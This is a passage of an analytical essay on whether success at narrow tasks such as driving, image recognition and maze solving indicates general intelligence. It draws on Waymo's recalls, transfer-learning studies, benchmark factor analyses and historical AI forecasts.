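Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* cites 36,640 road deaths in one year. At that rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles of driving, though chance could easily make it one or five. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies the safety of driverless cars, told the magazine that Waymo would need about a billion miles. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to report deaths separately.

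The other question is whether a particular version of the software is safe. Waymo combines the miles from every version to get enough data. In October 2025 NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, a version in use for nine weeks would account for about 18 million miles, or 7% of the total to June 2026. If that version had twice the crash rate of the others, the overall rate would rise by only about 7%.

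The figures also cover only one company, Waymo. In 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

### School buses

In September 2025, a new version of Waymo's software introduced a fault that the crash figures could not show. American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars began to stop or slow down for such buses and then drive on. NHTSA opened an investigation that October because a taxi in Atlanta had driven past the whole left side of a bus, close to where students were getting off. In a letter described by Michigan Public (2025), the school district in Austin reported that a taxi had passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

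The cause was a conflict between two rules. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, explains that the cars have a feature to keep them out of the way of "priority vehicles" such as buses. The feature had worked acceptably for some time, but the new version changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. With those predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting taxi as an obstruction to the bus, and the taxi drove on to clear the way.

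Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall was a formal report of the defect and its remedy, and the cars did not go back to a workshop. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that "holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better." The company thought the correction was sufficient and declined Texas officials' request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

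Violations continued after the recall, and Austin's schools had documented 23 in total by late January (Education Week, 2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked, on 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) explains that NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

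NHTSA's finding shows that the correction did not end the problem, but the correction may still have reduced it. The faulty version was on the road for only about two months, and the period afterwards was much longer, with more cars. If there had been 12 incidents in the first two months and 14 in the next ten, most would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than three-quarters. NHTSA keeps the totals confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change.

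In January 2026 a Waymo also struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a separate investigation of that crash.

### Floodwater and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and describes only an interim remedy, in which Waymo changed its maps and added weather rules to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood.

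Problems on freeways lasted longer. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the errors to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June after updating the software.

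From 1 October to 6 November there were eight more incidents in closed lanes. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, but three days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). Another car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo also stopped freeway driving everywhere else. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

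Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car obeyed the officer, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and pointed out that nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes.

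The comparison leaves out freeways, so the freeway incidents wouldn't affect the 95% or the 82% even if there had been collisions. The incidents also show a risk that human drivers, who mostly make their mistakes separately, don't pose. Every Waymo runs much the same software, so several cars can make the same mistake at the same cones on the same day.

### Seeing, planning or understanding

| Incident | What the software detected | What went wrong |
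| --- | --- | --- |
| School buses, 2025 | The bus, and usually the need to stop | It treated the waiting taxi as an obstruction |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Water that might be too deep | The car slowed down but did not stop |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Not the closure | The cars drove past the signs |
| Lanes between cones, May 2026 | Unclear from Waymo's account | It missed the zone, or ranked other hazards above it |
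| Officer at a junction, 2026 | The officer and the signals | The officer disappeared from view |

Only the Phoenix incidents look like simple failures of perception, and even there the system missed something that is not an object in ImageNet's sense. A system could detect every cone on a road and still not recognise that together they close a lane. Some cones may lie at an angle, or a truck may have just driven through and left a gap, but a person can still infer the closure from knowing why road crews put cones out.

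The closed lanes also involve pathfinding, as a fence missing from a map does. The software has to detect the closure and remove the lane from the graph. This is part of formulating the problem, which A* does not do for its user.

The school bus and flood incidents were mostly failures of understanding, because the software had the relevant facts and drew the wrong conclusion. A person who knows why a school bus has stopped would not try to clear the way for it while children were getting off. This was arguably a planning error too, since Waymo responded by changing which rule takes priority. But a programmer has to foresee each pair of rules that might conflict, whereas a driver who knows the reason for a rule can settle many conflicts without such preparation. The incident with the officer is simpler, since a human driver would remember that somebody was standing behind the van and would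 wait.

These labels are based on short descriptions by the company, which had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. No public explanation exists for the later school-bus incidents, which may have had a different cause from the first ones.

### From modules to trained models

Early driverless taxis divided the work of driving among separate programs, much as the winner of DARPA's 2007 race had, but developers increasingly used trained networks for perception and then for predicting what other road users would do.

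Waymo has since moved towards large models that do several of these jobs together. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental model built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. EMMA took in camera images and directly produced the car's future path, along with the positions of other road users. It could handle only a few frames at a time and did not use lasers or radar, so the taxis did not use it. By the end of 2025, Waymo had described a single "foundation model" for its driving system. One part quickly combines the data from all the sensors, and another, trained with the help of Gemini, is meant for rare situations that require wider knowledge, such as a burning vehicle ahead. A separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

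This makes it harder to call driving a narrow task. If a model trained on a wide range of text and pictures helps a car deal with a burning vehicle, then driving requires some general knowledge. The finished system still only drives, though, so this doesn't show that the car has general intelligence.

The school-bus fault also shows that learned predictions and older priorities still have to work together. A change to one part made an acceptable rule in another part dangerous. DARPA's managers had this sort of dependence in mind when they warned against simply adding up solved components.

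### What supports the cars

Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has mapped in advance, and only in conditions it has approved. Before opening a new area, it runs closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads. When the cars meet something they can't handle, Waymo can change where and when they drive instead of changing the software. It did this after the flood and again in November, when it took the cars off the freeways. This is sensible engineering and part of why the crash figures are so good, but the figures therefore measure the cars together with people's decisions about where and when they may drive.

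People also help during trips. In an unusual situation, a car can contact a remote assistant, who gives it more information about its surroundings. Waymo says this has been part of the design from the beginning and is one reason the service could grow safely. It also says an outside audit found the system to be autonomous by the industry's standards. The remedy for the construction zones included more remote assistance. Waymo's safety data don't include how often cars ask for help or how often the answer prevents a mistake, so we can't tell from them how well the software would do by itself. Remote assistants answer questions but don't steer, so they could hardly be responsible for the low crash rate at junctions, where a car has a second or less to react. Their help probably matters most in the odd situations that look most like tests of general intelligence.

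### How far the ability extends

Within its domain, Waymo's system is safer than the average human driver, by a margin too large for the known weaknesses of the comparison to explain. That domain includes city streets with pedestrians, cyclists, double-parked vans and people who run red lights, all of which DARPA left out or controlled in 2007. The similar injury rates in five areas suggest that the ability carries over from one city to another, at least after mapping and local tests.

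Moving onto freeways was a much smaller step than moving to another kind of task, because the cars, the cities and most of the traffic rules were the same. Even so, the cars' excellent record on surface streets was little help in predicting that they would drive into closed freeway lanes, or that two rounds of new software would fail to stop them. A person who has learned to drive in a city may be nervous on the first few freeway trips, but already knows that a row of cones can mark a closed lane.

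## Whether skill at one task predicts skill at others

How much a milestone shows about general intelligence depends on how well a machine's skill at one task predicts its skill at others. Waymo's trouble on freeways suggests that a machine can do well at one task and still struggle with a closely related one. Researchers have studied this by retraining image networks for new tasks, comparing many models' scores on many tests, and giving general-purpose models the old problems of finding routes and recognising objects in pictures.

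### From ImageNet to other pictures

Transfer means using what a system learned on one task to do better on another. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, measured it for 16 convolutional networks, whose accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. They adapted each network to 12 other collections of pictures, including foods, birds, cars, flowers and textures, in three ways:

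- With fixed features, they left the trained network as it was and added a simple new final stage. The correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on the 12 collections was 0.99, where 1 means that the results lie exactly on a rising straight line.
- With fine-tuning, they went on training the whole network on the new pictures. The correlation was 0.96.
- From scratch, they kept the network's design but started again with random weights, so that nothing learned from ImageNet carried over. The correlation was 0.55. It was 0.86 on the five largest collections and only 0.29 on the seven smallest.

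So within this group of tasks, an ImageNet score was an excellent guide. But the 0.99 correlation depended on training all the networks in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used versions of the networks that other researchers had published, the correlation for fixed features was low and not statistically significant. A few common training tricks caused the drop. They changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but changed accuracy on the other collections by about as much as the difference between the best network and the worst.

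ImageNet training also helped little with some tasks. The best network for telling car models apart got 93.3% right with ImageNet training and 92.7% without it. For aircraft types, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%.

Five years later, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, repeated the exercise with pictures that people had collected for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to designs from 2022, on six tasks. For the networks above 70% on ImageNet, they calculated how many points each extra ImageNet point was worth on the new task:

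| Task | Gain per extra ImageNet point |
| --- | --- |
| Proteins in microscope pictures | 0.29 |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | 0.11 |
| Melanoma in pictures of skin | 0.05 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Diabetic eye disease in pictures of the retina | 0.01 |
| Types of land in satellite pictures | 0.00 |

A network ten points better on ImageNet would therefore be about a tenth of a point better at grading eye disease. The networks still had room to improve at grading eye disease, so a ceiling on scores does not explain the small difference. The winner of a public competition on the same task had scored 0.936, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. Fang and colleagues improved their results through work on the task itself, using larger pictures, more varied training and extra data. They got 0.896 from ResNet-50 and 0.890 from ResNet-152, a deeper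 network that does better on ImageNet.

Fang and colleagues found that the images in all 12 of Kornblith's collections came from the web, often through the same search engines and photo sites as ImageNet. Even for subjects as different as food and birds, such photographs are usually clear, centred pictures that somebody chose to post. This is probably the main reason the two studies disagree, since they covered a similar range of networks. Across the full range, from AlexNet upwards, better ImageNet networks did tend to do better on the practical tasks too, so the early progress on ImageNet was more widely useful than the later progress.

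Even perfect transfer between these tasks would show only that skill carries over within vision. In every case the network received a grid of pixels and chose from a list of labels, and the researchers retrained at least its last stage on labelled examples. Its filters for edges, textures and shapes carried over to the new task. Those filters have nothing to detect in a sentence or a logic puzzle, and an image network has no input for words. The general method of training large networks also worked for language, but engineers had to build new networks and train them on text.

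### The shared factor in language models' scores

Language models can attempt many kinds of test without retraining, so researchers can ask whether models that do well on one also do well on the others. Here are invented scores for five models on three tests:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading | Average after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 50 | 70 | −1.2 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 75 | −0.9 |
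| C | 30 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 70 | 90 | 0.9 |
| E | 50 | 80 | 85 | 1.2 |

The models rank in nearly the same order on every test. The correlation is 0.9 between maths and coding, 0.9 between maths and reading, and 0.8 between coding and reading. To combine the tests fairly, a researcher first rescales each column to an average of 0 and the same spread, because the reading scores are spread only half as widely as the others. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The three weights are almost equal here, so the sum is close to the plain average in the last column. It accounts for 91% of the variation in the table, so one number for each model gives nearly as much information as the three test scores.

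The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests go together in this way, and he called the shared factor *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. He found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 language models with complete results on five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding.

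Larger samples give lower figures, though most are still above the human range. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies. One, by Ilić and Gignac in 2024, found a single factor that explained 65.6% of the variation. The other, of 29 models, found separate but moderately correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

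Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how models rank on different tests. The median correlation was 0.79 for two tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test was therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a mathematics test as to its rank on another coding test.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, taller children tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but a tall ten-year-old doesn't necessarily know more words than a short one. Similarly, almost any model from 2025 beats almost any model from 2019 on everything. Krakauer divided his models into periods to reduce this effect. On four tests, the first factor's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80%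 in the next period, and 64% for models released after September 2024. In that last period, developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The drop would be important if real, but the last period contains only four models, and Krakauer says the data can't confirm it.

### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and supposed that

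score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For WinoGrande, a test of common sense about short sentences, Ho and colleagues fixed D at 0 and α at 1. They estimated C at 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%.

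They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The capability number also predicted a result outside the benchmarks: the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model can complete at a given success rate. It accounted for 85% of the variation in that length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

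This is good evidence that a single number is useful, but weaker evidence that models have a single underlying ability, because Ho and colleagues assumed one number from the start for simplicity and write that it can't fully describe a model. The errors also follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a test with pictures, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on that test.

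Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern using much the same data. The first component accounted for about half the variation and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, but it had positive weights on working through tasks on a computer and negative weights on vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague who saw the weights said, "it's Claude", and the five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models.

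The article calls the two explanations for the large first component "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, the skills are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately and the scores rise together. Benchmark scores look almost the same either way. The second component is weak evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

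How to interpret a milestone depends on which explanation is right. A jump in one skill is a sign that others have improved or soon will if the deep explanation is right, but mainly shows where a developer spent its money if the contingent one is. Both are probably partly true, since training on ordinary text improved many language skills at once, and developers also pay for a great deal of specialised training.

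*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should stop looking for a single intelligence behind models' performance and instead measure generality, defined as average performance over a range of tasks. The paper compares models' scores on ARC, the puzzle benchmark that Chollet published with his definition of intelligence, with results from LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. A model that does better on ARC is not necessarily better on LMArena, or on practical tests of question answering, programming and extracting names from text. The paper also argues that scores on different tests can correlate because the tests make overlapping demands.

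Their data are two charts without correlation coefficients, so they can't overturn the findings from larger samples. Particular pairs of tests can disagree even when the median correlation is about 0.7, and LMArena votes may partly reflect tone and layout. But the recommendation is sensible even if one factor accounts for most of the variation, because a buyer who needs a model to extract names should test it on that task.

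None of these correlations applies to a system built for one task. Suppose the invented table also included a calculator program that scores 50 on maths and 0 on coding and reading. Judging by model E, which has the same maths score, we would expect it to score 80 on coding. Adding the program lowers the correlation between maths and coding from 0.9 to about zero. The shared factor describes differences among models of one broad kind, the only kind the studies included. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its capability index even though they are very capable in their own domain. An image classifier or a route planner could not take most of the tests.

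### Directions from a network without a map

One experiment with routes shows how narrow a skill can be even within a single task. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the type used for language models on directions through Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "south-west", but no map. The researchers generated the examples from a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some networks on shortest paths and another on random walks.

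The network trained on shortest paths gave the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, and nearly every turn it proposed was legal. Vafa and colleagues then checked whether it had learned the streets or only what routes usually look like. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, any continuation possible after one is possible after the other. The network's continuations followed this rule in only about 10% of cases.

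They also forced detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. This is the share of trips that stayed on real streets and arrived:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

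A training route has about 40 moves on average, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of trips. The fall from 99% to 69% suggests that the network trained on shortest paths failed on most of the trips with detours. A* would not have this problem, because it can search again from wherever the driver ends up.

The network trained on random walks did much better but also made mistakes. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by its routes, it included streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

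Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the network did contain an accurate map. They could identify the taxi's position from the activity in one layer with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The network also used this information. When they altered its activity to represent a corner next to the destination, it made the move that would reach the destination from that corner. A separate signal gave the direction of the destination, and when they removed it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

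The network made these mistakes because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When a trip is long and the taxi is still far from its goal, a situation that rarely appeared in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The pattern for a different intersection can then take over, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. In one common type of failure, removing the interfering activity cut the probability the network gave to illegal turns by 80%.

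This corrects Vafa's conclusion about the random-walk network, since a bad map drawn from a network's behaviour doesn't prove that the network contains a bad map. The correction applies only to that network, and not to the one trained on shortest paths, which gave more direct routes but handled detours far worse. The behaviour is not in dispute. Success on ordinary trips was a poor guide to success on trips with detours, even though the city, streets and destinations were the same.

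### General-purpose models on mazes and maps

Vafa's networks could do nothing but give directions. The reverse test takes models that can do a great many things and checks whether they can find a route. In Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, from November, seven models solved mazes and levels of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The researchers gave every board both as a picture and as a grid of text symbols. A model that fails only on the picture has trouble seeing the board, while one that fails on both has trouble with the rules or the planning. These are some of the success rates when a model had to give its whole plan at once:

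| Model | Maze, picture | Maze, text | Sokoban, picture | Sokoban, text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 97.8% | 98.7% | 82.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-6.1 (OpenAI) | 89.3% | 82.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (open model) | 13.8% | 48.9% | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| Random moves | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

When the models could make up to three moves before seeing the board again, Gemini solved every maze from pictures and GPT-6.1 solved 99.6%. So by late 2026 the best general-purpose models could solve ordinary mazes. Sokoban is harder because one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and most of the two models' remaining failures in this version ended that way.

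Alberto Rodriguez Salgado's *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on 110 maze pictures and found that they turn the picture into a text grid and then search the grid step by step, whereas people follow the paths with their eyes. (BFS is breadth-first search, which is equivalent to A* with an estimate of 0 when all steps are the same length.) GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the 100 standard mazes but only four of the ten hardest, where the search exceeded its limit on text. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% from the pictures and 90% when given the correct grid, so it could search well but had misread many of the mazes.

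Even GPT-6.1 reads boards less reliably than its maze results suggest. When Zhang and colleagues drew maze boards in flat colours without grid lines, it correctly gave the row and column of a marked square 43.3% of the time. With row and column numbers along the edges, it was right 88.8% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer by training only the vision part of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to read Sokoban boards, without teaching it to solve them. Its success rate on Sokoban pictures, with the board shown again every few moves, rose from 5.8% to 20.4%. On mazes, which it had not trained on, its success rate at giving a whole plan rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. Another model of the same design also learned to read boards and located squares with perfect accuracy, but it still solved almost no Sokoban levels because it could not apply the rules to what it had read. Training the first model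 on finished solutions did not help it with pictures and lowered its success rate on text boards from 32.4% to 18.7%.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one skill and measured the effect on the others. A new skill helped with another task only when it was the one missing part. Solving a component such as object identification can therefore help a lot or very little, depending on the rest of the system.

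Other tests from 2026 gave worse results, though some used older models. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), models moved through small mazes one step at a time. In a few runs on one group of mazes, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. In *Paint What You See* (2026), models had to draw the route with a brush. GPT-5.5 got a perfect score on a simple maze after undoing 25 strokes, but no model finished the harder one.

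*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) added switches and gates to some mazes. Its three main models, from the Claude, Kimi and Qwen families, succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts, all on mazes that had no gate and a best route of 45 actions or fewer. The study also included newer models, so this figure doesn't show the current limit. The way a model has to act clearly matters as well as the maze, since GPT-5.5 did very well on whole mazes in one study and poorly with single steps in another.

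Fewer up-to-date tests use real maps. *MapReason-OSM* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MapEval, on which no model exceeded 67% and all were more than 20 points behind people. In *TransitLM* (2026), six general-purpose models planned public-transport journeys in four cities. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but it gave exactly the right route only 40.2% of the time, and about a quarter of its routes did not connect. The models had no map, so the test mostly measured whether they remembered the stations and lines, and a visitor without a map would do no better. When given a full description of each problem, the same Gemini model solved more planning problems than the best planning program.

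### Counting eggs

Simple visual judgements are a better test than mazes of whether general-purpose models lack an ability that nearly everyone has. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains 2,876 questions on tasks such as counting objects, following lines and comparing colours. One question is how many eggs the three trays in a picture can hold. The researchers kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly, and they removed questions that a model could answer without the picture.

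Of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best. It answered 65.6% correctly, even though one right answer in three attempts was enough. Its results varied a great deal by type of question:

| Type of question | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising colours | 65.4% | 69.2% |
| Recognising actions and interactions | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Identifying abstract concepts | 48.5% | 63.6% |
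| Counting | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks because Su and colleagues also removed questions that models found too easy. The benchmark therefore consists of questions that people can answer but models often can't. Narayanan's criticism of Moravec's paradox applies here too, because questions chosen this way will show a gap whatever the typical visual question is like. The 65.6% is not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra misjudges an ordinary picture, but the best model tested still failed on nearly a thousand questions that three out of three people could answer.

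The gap is also closing. OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.7% on counting and 37.2% on colours, against Astra's 27.5% and 65.4%.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), from October, suggests that models fail at visual tasks more because of perception than reasoning. It pools 24 models' first attempts at 522 intuitive visual tasks, and about two-thirds of those attempts failed. For tasks with still pictures, 66% of the failures came from misreading the scene. The models got an object's orientation wrong, mistook it for something else, misjudged whether it would fit, or treated two things that overlapped in the picture as lined up in space. Giving some of the models tools and several steps to work with reduced most kinds of error by 19 to 37%, but the mistakes about overlap hardly changed.

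### Mathematics without reliable counting

In the same month as the egg-tray test, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is roughly that no reasonably short series of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. A computer can check every step of both proofs. Models from the same companies and year could prove research mathematics but not reliably count the objects in a photograph, though the systems that wrote the proofs may not be the ones that took Su's test.

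Neurologists treat two abilities as separate when one patient has lost the first and kept the second, and another patient the reverse. By that standard, pathfinding and object identification are completely separable from general ability in specialized systems. A* finds perfect routes and EVA-02 names pictures more accurately than GPT-5.4, but neither can do anything else. General-purpose models show the reverse only partly, because the best of them solve mazes and name most objects but are weak at particular judgements such as counting and reading positions.

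General ability can also make up for poor vision. A model that turns a maze into text and searches the text can solve the maze by reasoning well, provided the text is accurate. This is why Claude Opus 4.7 could go from 31% to 90% without any change to its reasoning. Success on a maze picture is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have searched through a few thousand words of text instead of seeing the paths as a person does.

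The results fit the modest version of Moravec's observation, that what is hard for people can differ from what is hard for machines. They fit poorly with the bolder version, in which reasoning is a thin layer on top of perception and movement. A model that miscounts eggs helped settle a conjecture that mathematicians had worked on for more than 40 years, which should not be possible if reasoning depended on human-like perception.

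## Forecasts drawn from milestones, and how they turned out

Many people who saw a machine pass a milestone wrote down what they expected next, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. The forecasts often combine two inferences: that a machine that can do one task will soon have general intelligence and do everything else, and that a machine that has done something once in a demonstration will soon be a dependable product that does it every day. Forecasters have often been right about one and wrong about the other.

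### Life magazine on Shakey

In November 1970, Darrach's Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* introduced Shakey to the general public. Darrach described watching the robot look into one room after another until it found a block on a platform. It then pushed a ramp up to the platform, climbed it and pushed the block off. He thought the task would challenge a lively four-year-old, and he concluded that machines can think.

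Darrach also expected the robot to be useful soon. He wrote that with very little change it could work in warehouses, libraries and assembly lines, and that with the right equipment it could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. Its builders could teach it to recognise a familiar face "merely by adding a few equations". For general intelligence he relied on Marvin Minsky, whom he quoted as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years", or by 1978 at the latest. Other researchers told him this was somewhat wishful, and many said "give us 15 years", which meant 1985.

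Minsky denied the quotation. Muehlhauser (2016) collected the evidence while reviewing past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computers during his visit. Both men had good reason to disown an embarrassing article, and Muehlhauser was still looking for a copy of the rebuttal in 2016. But Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald", so his quotations don't deserve much trust.

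According to Nilsson's (2010) history of the field, the robot did carry out the task with the ramp. Its builders described it much more modestly than Darrach did. Nilsson quotes a project report that gave little reason to expect a moon explorer. It called the robot "easily confused" and its surroundings a dull place where "even time stands still until the robot moves". The robot could not take on a second problem until it had finished the first.

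Even without the famous quotation, Minsky's record includes a failed forecast from 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He later recalled giving the director Stanley Kubrick a more cautious forecast, that computers in 2001 would speak clearly but probably wouldn't understand much of what they said. That was about right, but a memory recorded decades afterwards is much weaker evidence than a dated forecast.

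### What other early researchers expected

Quotations like Minsky's come from the optimistic end of the field. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Few people would say such a machine existed by 2022, so the largest group was probably right.

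Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People who quote this usually omit his expectation that humans would keep their greatest economic advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. He distinguished between what machines could do and what it would be economical to have them do, but he overestimated what they could do by 1980.

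The mathematician I. J. Good was one of the few forecasters who explained how they got from a milestone to a date. In 1962 he argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only about a million of those years to give it human form, so the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the young Isaac Newton's only a little more than that. He guessed that the whole sequence would be finished in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. His sequence assumes the continuum that Dreyfus objected to, with animals as the steps. Language models later learned to do mathematics without anyone first building a machine with a lizard's intelligence.

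Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made better forecasts than Darrach, reasoning from how the machines worked rather than from what one of them had just done. In 1961 he pointed out that computers could do long calculations easily but had great difficulty recognising patterns. He suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of machine, in which no single component has a simple function that anyone could describe. Neural networks fit that description fairly well. Two years later he added that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets within a decade or two, and there were none.

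### Deadlines for driverless cars

Forecasts after DARPA's races were mostly about products, so they are easier to check. General Motors, which sponsored the winning car in 2007, announced its expectations two months after the race. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has made the best-known promises since.

| Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| General Motors, January 2008: driverless cars on the road by about 2018 | None on sale by then; GM closed its driverless-taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024 |
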